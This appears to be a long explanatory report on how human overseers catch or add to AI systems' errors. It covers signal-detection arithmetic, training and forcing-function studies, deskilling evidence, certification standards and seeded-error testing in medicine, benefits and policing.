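In the simplest model, an overseer's impressions of correct outputs and of wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their peaks. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual formula, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a rate into standard deviations. Here H is the share of wrong outputs she overrides, and F is the share of correct outputs she overrides. An overseer with an H of 60 per cent and an F of 10 per cent has a d′ of about 1.5. If both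 rates were 60 per cent, her d′ would be zero, meaning she could not tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

Accuracy alone does not distinguish an overseer's sensitivity from her threshold. If a system is right in 95 per cent of cases and she accepts every output, her decisions are also 95 per cent accurate, although she has caught none of its errors.

Suppose the hospital now urges its radiologists to be more suspicious. They have the same scans, knowledge and time as before, so they are no better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, but they override on weaker evidence. H and F both rise, because the radiologists override more wrong outputs and also more correct ones that look odd.

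Overseers adjust their threshold for overriding a system to the consequences they expect, so an employer can change it without telling them how suspicious to be. Blaming staff for missed errors lowers the threshold, and requiring a written justification for every override raises it. To catch more errors without wrongly overriding more correct outputs, overseers need higher sensitivity (the ability to tell the two apart), which requires better information, more time or better knowledge of where the system fails.

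Some kinds of help improve only one of the two rates. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that showing people an AI model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. For an overseer, that pattern would mean a lower F and much the same H. This would be useful, but people who call for human oversight usually hope for a higher H.

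### How an overseer can add errors

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

An AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. The overseer corrects 30 of the 50 errors (60 per cent) and misses 20. She also wrongly overrides 95 of the 950 correct outputs (10 per cent). After her review, 115 cases are wrong, more than double the original 50, even though she caught most of the system's errors.

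Using the bell-curve model, the next table keeps her sensitivity the same and moves only her threshold.

| Threshold | H | F | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Very reluctant to override | 21% | 1% | 11 | 10 | 49 |
| As in the example | 60% | 10% | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| More suspicious | 76% | 20% | 38 | 190 | 202 |

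At this level of sensitivity, even the best possible threshold would leave about 47 cases wrong, so changing her attitude can remove only about three errors in 50.

The general condition takes only a few steps. Let e be the AI's error rate, c1 the cost of an uncaught error and c2 the cost of a wrongful override. In any one case, the chance that the AI errs and the overseer catches it is H·e, and each catch saves c1. The chance that the AI is correct and she overrides it anyway is F·(1−e), and each such override costs c2. Oversight does more good than harm if

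H·e·c1 > F·(1−e)·c2.

If the costs are equal, H/F must exceed (1−e)/e. This threshold is 19 when the AI errs in 5 per cent of cases and 99 when it errs in 1 per cent. The overseer in the example has a ratio of 6, so she would help only if the system erred in more than one case in seven. With a 1 per cent error rate, 1,000 cases contain ten errors. If she catches six of them, she must spoil fewer than six of the 990 correct outputs. A more accurate system is harder to improve on, and the threshold quantifies Bainbridge's objection to having people check a machine that outperforms them.

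In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay summarising research, reports that human involvement tends to reduce the accuracy of AI-based decisions. It asks how doctors who are right in 80 per cent of cases could reliably spot the errors of a system that is right in 90 per cent.

Schlicker and colleagues' first ten cases came close to that situation. The AI was right in 90 per cent of them, and physicians who saw its recommendations were right in about 81 per cent. The physicians must therefore have rejected at least 9.5 per cent of its correct recommendations, and more if they caught any of its errors. In the last ten cases every recommendation was wrong, so the physicians' score of 58 per cent is also the rate at which they detected errors. That is only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, although the experimenters had also mismatched the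 sounds and pictures in those cases. The example's rates of 60 and 10 per cent are therefore not unfairly low.

### What the calculation assumes

The condition compares an overseer with someone who accepts every output, not with someone who works without the AI. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight could count as successful either if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. Oversight can pass one test and fail the other. When the system's reliability was 60 per cent or lower, the assisted physicians did better than the AI but worse than unassisted physicians, so a hospital would have done better to switch the system off.

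The calculation also assumes that each justified override produces the right answer. This holds for a yes-or-no output. If the officer rejects a false match, "not this man" is correct, even though the burglar is still unknown. But a caseworker who sees that a benefit amount is wrong may replace it with another wrong amount. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food benefits, treats flagging an error and correcting it as separate steps, and assumes that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors they are shown. At that rate, the overseer in the example would fix 24 errors instead of 30 and leave 121 cases wrong. The condition can account for this by multiplying H by the share of caught errors that she corrects.

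The overseer's time is missing too. If she costs the agency money or delays every payment by a week, the benefit must outweigh that as well.

### When the two mistakes have different costs

Treating false positives and false negatives as equally serious simplifies the arithmetic but rarely fits the work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* notes that physicians typically weight them differently because the consequences differ. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* describes the same imbalance in pill-checking software. A false alarm may cause a minor disruption, but a miss could lead to a dispensing error, so it makes sense to accept more false alarms.

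The cost ratios in this table are invented to show the effect, and the error rate is 5 per cent throughout.

| AI output | Uncaught error (c1) | Wrongful override (c2) | Assumed c1 : c2 | H/F must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No bleed" | The patient's bleed goes untreated | An unnecessary further check | 20 : 1 | 0.95 |
| "Bleed" | Unnecessary treatment | The patient's bleed goes untreated | 1 : 20 | 380 |
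| Face match | Wrongful arrest | The police lose a lead | 10 : 1 | 1.9 |
| Fraud flag | A family wrongly loses its benefits | An improper payment continues | 5 : 1 | 3.8 |

With errors weighted this way, the overseer whose ratio is 6 does more good than harm in three of the four rows, even though she increases the total number of errors. The exception is the radiologist who overrides an alarm. A radiologist should readily question the software's all-clear but be reluctant to question its alarms, so telling her to be "more critical of the AI" would be bad advice about alarms.

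If the required ratio is below 1, even a radiologist who overrode at random would reduce the expected harm, so the hospital should not act on the all-clear without a full reading of the scan. The figure of 380 is probably too high, because e should be the error rate for alarms alone, and alarms for a rare condition are often false. If half the alarms were false, the required ratio would fall to 20.

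For the officer, the balance depends on the case. Rejecting a true match to a burglar may lose the police a lead that they can replace with other evidence. If the suspect is likely to hurt someone that night, c2, the harm from rejecting a true match, is much greater. Further inquiries often do less harm than either an arrest or a rejection, so a force that offers its officers only those two choices makes both kinds of mistake more harmful than necessary.

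The consequences of an error depend on what the caseworker's agency does with a flag. If payments continue while she asks for documents, a false flag may take up an afternoon of the family's time, but if payments stop, the family may be unable to pay the rent. She can't catch the model's errors among claims that it passes and she never sees, so her H for those claims is zero, however able she is. For the claims she does see, she can't choose a sensible threshold unless the agency decides how many improper payments it will accept to spare one family a wrongful stop. If it leaves that decision to her, two equally able caseworkers may treat the same family differently.

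## Does training make people better at catching AI errors?

Training may make overseers better at telling the AI's errors from its correct outputs, or only more suspicious of all its outputs. If staff override the software more often after a course, their manager can't tell from that alone which has happened. Readers of a trial that reports only a single accuracy score can't tell either.

Most of the experiments tested engineering students, online workers or doctors with written cases, in conditions much calmer than a caseworker's ordinary afternoon.

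### Courses and warnings

The simplest kind of course teaches what AI does and where it goes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether wrong AI advice could still mislead doctors who had taken such a course. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. It covered the capabilities of large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), how to write prompts and evaluate the answers critically.

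Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation on any of them, alongside the usual references. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to have access to ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations and another 22 to have access to a version with deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

Reviewers who did not know the group assignments gave the first group an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent. The statistically adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

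The 14-point gap across all six cases probably understates how much the wrong advice affected participants who read it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The errors were also confined to three of the cases. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

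The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to AI errors. It can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. The trial also had no group working without AI. The first group got good advice on all six cases and the second group on only three, so some of the gap may reflect the good advice the second group missed rather than harm from the errors. Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole gap to automation bias, which this design can't establish.

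*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning*, an earlier Pakistani trial, has a similar limit because the researchers trained all 60 physicians before testing them.

Older research on automation gives little reason to expect much from instruction alone. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Experience may still reduce it, as it did in a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. A course that halved the number of missed errors would also be worth having, even if it didn't eliminate the bias.

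### Practice with failures

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared warning people that an automated aid can fail with letting them experience its failures. They recruited 24 engineering students, excluded one for not following instructions, and had the rest run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on the system's readings, each of which appeared for ten seconds.

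The experimenters told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, it worked perfectly for half of them. For the others, it failed to report two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them about these misses in feedback.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent failed to notice the miss in time, compared with 18.2 per cent of those who had experienced misses in training. The students with that experience had also been checking the system more often while no alarm was showing, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

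When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups hardly differed: 22.2 per cent of the warned students and 18.2 per cent of the others failed to notice. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. Learning this from a failure in a hospital rather than in a simulation could leave a patient with an untreated bleed.

On the last fault, the aid did raise the alarm but gave a false diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students carried out the wrong repair. The two groups did about equally badly. Most of the students who followed the false diagnosis had not checked all the readings they needed to prove it wrong, but about a fifth had.

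Bahner and colleagues also describe a complementary experiment from 2006, in which Manzey, Bahner and Hueper exposed trainees to false diagnoses instead of missed faults. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that failures might occur, but they did not check more when the aid reported nothing. Bahner and colleagues report a gain in checking but do not claim that fewer trainees went on to follow a false diagnosis. Some people check and still get it wrong, but more checking should help. In Bahner and colleagues' own experiment, the students who rejected the false diagnosis had earlier looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings, against 49 per cent among those who accepted it.

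Trainees therefore need to practise catching each kind of error a tool can make. A radiologist who practises only on bleeds that the software missed may search unmarked scans more carefully without getting better at rejecting false alarms. The evidence for this is old and comes from only 23 students. Each was shown one false diagnosis in the same session as the training, so it isn't known what they would have remembered a month later.

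Related work supports the idea that people learn more from an aid's failures than from its working correctly. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether this was their first or second failure. The failures affected people's later behaviour more than the time spent with the working aid did.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people a generative AI tool for making diagrams and set its error rate at 10, 30 or 50 per cent. The more errors people saw, the less they used the tool. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Using a tool less is sensible if it is often wrong, but people can do that without being able to tell which outputs are wrong. A course filled with spectacular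 failures may therefore teach radiologists to reject good outputs as well as bad ones. Practice cases need to include plenty of correct outputs, and trainers need to count how often trainees reject those as well as how often they catch errors.

### Finding out who was right

A caseworker who overrides a fraud flag may never hear whether the claim was honest. Without that information, practice may only make her faster.

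In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answer after each question, and within a few rounds they had adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare in ordinary use, because people tend to consult a model about things they do not know and may learn the truth much later, if at all. The researchers therefore expected people to adjust less well without feedback and ran a second experiment to test this.

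A training course can use cases with known answers, which the job itself does not provide. A hospital could use scans of patients whose diagnoses were later confirmed by surgery or further imaging, and a benefits agency could use closed investigations. The agency's cases would be weaker training material because it probably investigated the claims that its old model flagged, so it would know little about fraud among the rest.

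Feedback may also change what people say about an AI system without changing what they do. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail: people's stated belief about the AI doesn't change, it moves in the right direction but too little, or it changes but their reliance on the AI doesn't. After a course, a caseworker might be counted as a success because she wrote on the evaluation form that the model is unreliable for self-employed people, yet still accept its next flag on a self-employed claimant.

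*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested how well people learned to identify blasts, which are immature blood cells, in images. Participants first trained with the right answer after every attempt, then practised with an AI prediction after every attempt, and finally took a test without feedback. The group that saw the AI's original probabilities became better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. But they gained little or no advantage over the other participants in telling blasts from other cells.

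Oddly, the probabilities that helped were the less well calibrated ones. If that result holds up, a trainer can't assume that people learn most from the most accurate display. Better calibration still helps an overseer judge when to ask a colleague, but on its own it would not help her recognise more of the AI's errors.

Medical schools have begun to combine teaching with this sort of practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked in a web application with a built-in chatbot. To find out what the practice adds, a school would have to compare these students with others who only heard the lecture.

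### Changing the task instead of the person

Employers can also change the order in which overseers see information instead of training them. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think when deciding. Clinicians used checklists and diagnostic time-outs in this way before anyone applied the idea to AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies of clinical decisions in which such steps improved diagnostic accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias did.

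They tested three of these steps with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75 per cent of cases. Depending on the design, the workers had to decide first and could then revise their answer, wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, or click a button to see it. In the comparison designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In another design, the workers had no AI.

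| Result | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The last column pools the three forcing steps, which did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore supports making people think before they accept a suggestion, but it doesn't show that deciding first is the best way to do so. When the AI was wrong, people with the AI still did much worse than people without it, even with a forcing step.

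The forcing steps did not improve results overall, even though people caught more of the AI's errors. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, the averages imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with a forcing step, compared with about 72 per cent when they saw its suggestion at once. They had presumably rejected some good advice. These figures are rough because the published averages are rounded and adjusted, but they fit the trade-off between catching errors and wrongly overriding correct advice. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, a forcing step would lead to nearly four fewer correct answers per hundred cases. A hospital might still accept that loss for outputs such as "no bleed".

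Participants also rated the designs with a forcing step as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64 for those without. They handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a buyer who relied on satisfaction surveys would choose the wrong product. Buçinca and colleagues did not report how long each case took. The 30-second wait alone would add half an hour to a radiologist's work over 60 scans. Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion would add little time if she reads the whole scan anyway, but it would cancel the time saved if the hospital had bought the software to shorten her reading.

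The benefit was also uneven. The share of people who followed a wrong suggestion fell from 77 to 57 per cent among those who enjoy demanding mental work and from 50 to 37 per cent among the rest, though the second drop was not statistically significant.

Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding mental work. Because this task is much closer to a caseworker's than the one using pictures of meals, the result casts doubt on whether the method carries over to professional judgement.

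The same paper cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided. An explanation that takes the caseworker straight to the payslip behind a flag may therefore help her, while a list of ten weighted factors probably gives her more to read without making the flag easier to check.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several screen designs. People were better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones when the screen showed the AI's confidence, but had trouble rejecting incorrect ones when it showed visual explanations or charts of the AI's performance. Asking users to give feedback on the AI made no difference. Questions that prompted them to reflect improved their accuracy but made them worse at judging when to rely on the AI.

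The best format also depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident on visual puzzles but no more accurate than the AI's answer alone did. On questions from a law-school admission test, people agreed with correct answers and recovered from wrong ones most often when they saw explanations written by a language model. Deployers therefore still have to test a design on their own cases, even if it worked for another organisation.

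*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, reports the most encouraging result with professionals. It closely resembles the trial by Qazi and colleagues. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

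Both groups had training, so the difference must come from the cues. However, the traffic light was an average of ratings by three other language models, so it in effect gave the physicians a second opinion. This will help where the models disagree, but if they all miss the same wrong diagnosis, a green light could make the error harder to catch.

### Does unaided skill last?

An overseer who can catch errors today may lose the ability after a few years, or even months, of using the tool. The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy, where a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software at the end of 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the software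 was on.

The study covered only colonoscopies done without AI, and compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

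The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes a commentary in which Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that a fall at several centres and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior".

But the study is observational and had no comparison centre that continued without AI. The centres also took more patients from their waiting lists after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall in the detection rate remained after adjustment for age and sex. The researchers could not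 adjust for how long doctors looked while withdrawing the instrument, because nobody had recorded it. If busier doctors looked for less time, they would find fewer adenomas even if their skill had not declined.

The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, below the 28.4 per cent they had found earlier without AI, though the difference is not statistically significant. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, one would expect the software to restore at least their old rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because it had already affected the doctors who did the control examinations. A change in patients or pace would explain both figures more simply.

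The average number of advanced adenomas per examination, however, stayed at about 0.06. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to fall back by themselves. In another setting, endoscopists maintained their unaided detection rate after similar software was introduced, so a decline is not inevitable.

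Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it. These doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so they seem unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months. Budzyń and colleagues assume that doctors who come to rely on the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. A change in routine might quickly reverse that loss of effort, whereas a doctor who could no longer recognise adenomas would need retraining. The study gives hospitals a good reason to measure unaided performance, but it is a poor basis for estimating how fast skill decays.

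### Unaided practice and refreshers

Bainbridge recommended regular manual work, ideally in every shift, to counter fading skills. The Polish centres did something similar without intending to. Of the 1,382 examinations in the study that took place after the software arrived, 648 (47 per cent) were done without it. If deskilling caused the fall in detection, doing nearly half the examinations unaided did not prevent it.

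Perhaps the doctors needed feedback as well as practice, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. An unaided session would teach more if someone checked the result, for example by running the software afterwards and having a colleague review any disagreement. So far this is only a plausible suggestion. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work both with and without the software.

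The experiments described here do not show how often a hospital should retrain its staff, whether every three months or every three years. Bahner and colleagues tested their students straight after training, and Buçinca and colleagues' whole study took people about 15 minutes. The Polish figures show a lower rate over the first three months, but not when the fall began or how much practice would have reversed it. An employer that has only this evidence and chooses a yearly refresher is following custom, probably because budgets and appraisals are also yearly.

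The argument for retraining after specific events is stronger than the argument for retraining every year, although it too rests on reasoning and not on trials. A radiologist's knowledge of her tool can go out of date when a new version arrives, and a caseworker's can when her agency extends a fraud model to a benefit it was not trained on. Practising on a short set of new failures at that point would help more than seeing the same slides every year. A drop in an overseer's detection rate on test cases is another sensible reason to retrain.

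### A programme that an employer could defend

Hospitals and agencies have to prepare their overseers before perfect trials exist, but they can choose methods with some evidence behind them and say which parts are guesswork.

| Part of the programme | Grounds for including it | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| A short course on how this tool fails | An overseer can't look for failures nobody has told her about | Trained staff compared with untrained staff |
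| Practice on every type of failure, mixed with correct outputs | Bahner and colleagues found more checking and fewer unnoticed misses | Professionals, current AI, and a test weeks later |
| The right answer after each practice case | Feedback helped people to adjust their reliance on a language model | Whether they also catch more errors at work |
| An unaided judgement before the AI's output appears | Buçinca and colleagues found less overreliance, but later results conflict | Time per case and false overrides in live work |
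| Scored sessions without AI | The fall in detection at the Polish centres | Whether the sessions preserve skill, and how often staff need them |
| Retraining when the tool or its use changes | Knowledge of the old version may no longer apply | A comparison of different intervals |

If the budget covers only one of these, practice with answers is probably the best choice. A trainer can build it from the deployer's own past cases, and unlike a lecture, it also produces detection and false-override rates. The same cases could later be used as seeded errors in an examination, if the trainees have not already seen them. Police forces could teach face comparison the same way, using real matches and near misses instead of general advice to be careful.

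Employers could also supply some of the missing evidence, because they rarely train everyone at once. For example, several hospitals might plan to train half their radiologists in March and the other half in June. If they assign radiologists to the two groups at random and test everyone on the same scans in May, they will have the comparison with untrained colleagues that the Pakistani trials lacked. They could repeat the test in the autumn with new scans to see how much the March group had forgotten.

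## How can an overseer's competence be tested and certified?

A hospital can test its radiologists on practice cases and count how many of an AI tool's errors each of them catches. People outside the hospital don't see the results, and the hospital has an interest in good ones. Certification can help because an independent body examines the person against published requirements and confirms the result to anyone who asks.

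ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for bodies that certify people. ISO (2026) lists its third edition as published in March 2026. This edition replaces the 2012 edition and adds requirements for certification bodies that use AI in their own work, according to the foreword of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026).

ISO/IEC 17024 applies to the bodies that certify people. An accreditation body checks a certification body against the standard, and the certification body then examines people under a scheme, which is the set of rules for one kind of job. A radiologist could therefore hold a certificate under an accredited scheme, but it would be wrong to call her "ISO 17024 certified".

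### What a personal certificate requires

A certification scheme starts with a job analysis. According to *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a leaflet from Ireland's accreditation body, INAB, the scheme's developers identify the tasks a job involves and the competence each task needs. They then set any prerequisites, the content of the examination and how often people must renew their certification. The leaflet predates the standard's 2026 edition, but *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons* (Anastasopoulos, 2026) lists job analysis among the core concepts that the revision keeps.

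For the caseworker, the analysis would probably identify tasks such as interpreting a score, searching the file for evidence that a flag is wrong, restoring a payment and reporting a suspected fault in the model. A written exam can test whether she knows what a score of 80 means, but to test whether she notices wrong flags, an examiner has to give her cases that include them.

The final draft of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". Someone who can define automation bias but still accepts an AI system's incorrect flags would not meet that definition. Under the draft, exams can be written, oral, practical or observational, and scores should be consistent across times, places, examiners and versions of the exam. Consistency will be hard to achieve in an oversight exam built from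 real cases because two sets of scans, for example, are rarely equally difficult.

The examination must also be independent of the training. Under the final draft, a body that both trains and certifies people must show how it controls the threat to its impartiality. It may not suggest that its own course makes certification easier or cheaper, or require that course where an equivalent exists. Trainers may examine their own students only if the body shows how it manages the conflict of interest. Anastasopoulos describes this as a change from separation by rule to separation by evidence.

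Providers of AI systems are likely to put pressure on that rule. The company that sells the scan software often knows most about how it fails, so a hospital may want the company to train its radiologists. If the company also examined them, it would have two reasons to pass people. Customers dislike seeing their staff fail, and a high failure rate would suggest that the product is hard to oversee.

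Certificates must also expire, and INAB gives three years as the period of validity. The final draft requires every scheme to have criteria for renewing, suspending and withdrawing certificates, and the certification body must confirm on request whether a person's certificate is current. A claimant could then find out whether a named caseworker was qualified, which no register under the AI Act allows.

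The draft also provides for optional surveillance, meaning periodic performance checks between examinations. A scheme for overseers should probably include these checks, since unaided skill may fade well within three years.

Accreditation does not guarantee that an examination predicts performance at work. The International Accreditation Service's *Technical Note for AC474* (2026) reports that assessors commonly find certification schemes that lack systematic, ongoing validation. In some cases, the people who govern a scheme also do not represent the interested parties in a balanced way. If a scheme certifies people who oversee AI in benefits decisions, those parties ought to include claimants.

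### Certifying a person, an organisation or a product

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, which covers its policies, risk assessments, assigned roles and records. An auditor who certifies a hospital against it can check that the hospital has a procedure for training overseers, but doesn't examine the overseers. A hospital could follow its procedure perfectly and still have radiologists who miss most of their AI software's errors.

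A product certificate covers the software. IEEE, the engineers' association, runs the CertifAIEd programme, which assesses the ethics of autonomous systems and awards a mark to products. A good result might show that the provider has dealt with privacy and bias, but it can't show that a hospital's staff know when to reject the output.

Only a certificate for a person concerns what an overseer can do, and even that covers her performance under examination conditions.

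### What existing credentials examine

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) credential. IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates* (2025) describes a 100-question exam that lasts three hours, including an optional 15-minute break. Every version of the exam covers the same body of knowledge, so a radiologist and a caseworker would prepare for the same content. The IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study.

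An examination that is the same for all candidates may suit the compliance officer who writes a hospital's AI policy. It can't measure how well someone oversees a particular tool, because the candidates use different tools, or none.

IEEE also offers a CertifAIEd certificate for professionals, which it describes as suitable for people with at least a year's experience of using AI in areas such as business, operations or governance. The training and examination cover transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. IEEE fairly presents the certificate as proof of competence in applying its own ethics framework. That competence is much narrower than the competence needed to oversee a medical device.

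Candidates must pay for a preparation course as well as the examination. At IEEE's listed prices, a non-member who chooses self-study pays $649 for the examination and certificate and $799 for the course, or $1,448 in total. The final draft of ISO/IEC 17024 would bar a certification body from requiring its own course if an equivalent one existed elsewhere.

Neither credential certifies that its holder can catch errors in a given system. An employer might still value either one as evidence of AI literacy, provided it also tests people on the tool they use.

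### What the draft standards add

The European draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the English version on 7 August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The text may still change, because the public enquiry runs until 7 October 2026. AESIA's December 2025 guide names part 1 of the series as the draft that covers human oversight, but the subject now has its own part.

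Readers who have not bought the draft can see only its contents list, available from DIN. The list includes clauses on testing for automation bias, training material for overseers, and the competence of people who review remote biometric identifications, such as the officer's face match. The headings do not make clear whether the first clause requires a test of each overseer or only a test of the screen design with a few sample users, which would not show a police force how its own staff perform.

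The page numbers suggest that the clauses are too short to contain a detailed examination. The clause on testing for automation bias begins and ends on page 21, and the clause on reviewers' competence begins and ends on page 26. In both cases, the next clause starts on the same page.

The final draft of ISO/IEC 17024 cites ISO/IEC 42105 for additional information on human oversight. The citation concerns certification bodies' own use of AI. A body that uses AI, for example to watch candidates during an online examination, must provide human oversight of that AI and make sure its staff are competent to oversee it, which is the same problem the hospital faces. The citation doesn't establish that ISO/IEC 42105 has been published, so an employer should check its status before relying on it.

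A third draft, CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (prEN 18274, 2025), does cover personal competence, but for a different job. It is explicitly intended as a basis for a future certification scheme. Its AI ethicists are advisers who identify ethical concerns, run training and mediate disagreements, while an organisation's leaders make the final decision. The competences include stakeholder management and ethics-based auditing, and the draft sets no levels of proficiency. Someone with no experience of checking fraud flags could meet its requirements. The enquiry closed on 11 December 2025, and the listing gives July 2027 as the publication date.

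### Planting errors in a test environment

In a seeded-error test, examiners mix known wrong outputs with ordinary ones and record which errors the overseer catches. If they also record how many correct outputs she rejects, they can calculate both her detection rate and her false-override rate.

AESIA recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into high-risk systems to test overseers. In this mode, the system produces some deliberately wrong outputs, and the deployer analyses how staff respond, both before the system goes live and as a training exercise.

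The guide's two examples test whether overseers can correct an error as well as detect it. In the first, an insulin pump system proposes an unsuitable dose to a doctor based on abnormal blood values. To pass, the doctor must notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In the second, an official must notice that a proposed amount of aid doesn't match a family's income and needs, then supply the right range.

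AESIA restricts the mode that plants deliberate errors to test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. The argument is strong for an insulin pump, since the patient may inject a planted dose that the doctor misses. In a hospital's reading room, a planted "no bleed" result could delay treatment for a bleeding patient.

The restriction also protects trust, because staff who know when they are being tested have no reason to suspect that their employer has tampered with the outputs they rely on for real patients.

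People look harder for mistakes when they know they are being tested. A radiologist may catch nine in ten errors on a quiet afternoon with an examiner in the room, but far fewer at the end of a night shift. Her test result is therefore better evidence of her ability than of her usual performance.

Under AESIA's scheme, the provider supplies the forced-error function. If the provider also chose the errors, it might pick obvious ones or leave out ones that make its system look bad. A deployer can reduce this problem by adding wrong outputs from its own incident reports to the test.

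### Planting errors in live work

Airports test security officers during real work through threat image projection, in which software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb or other forbidden item into the image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the officer reports the item, then reveals that it was fictional. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* states that provision of the method for cabin baggage is regulated in the UK. QinetiQ also claims that the method improves motivation and vigilance, but it has an interest in the method because it manages the images.

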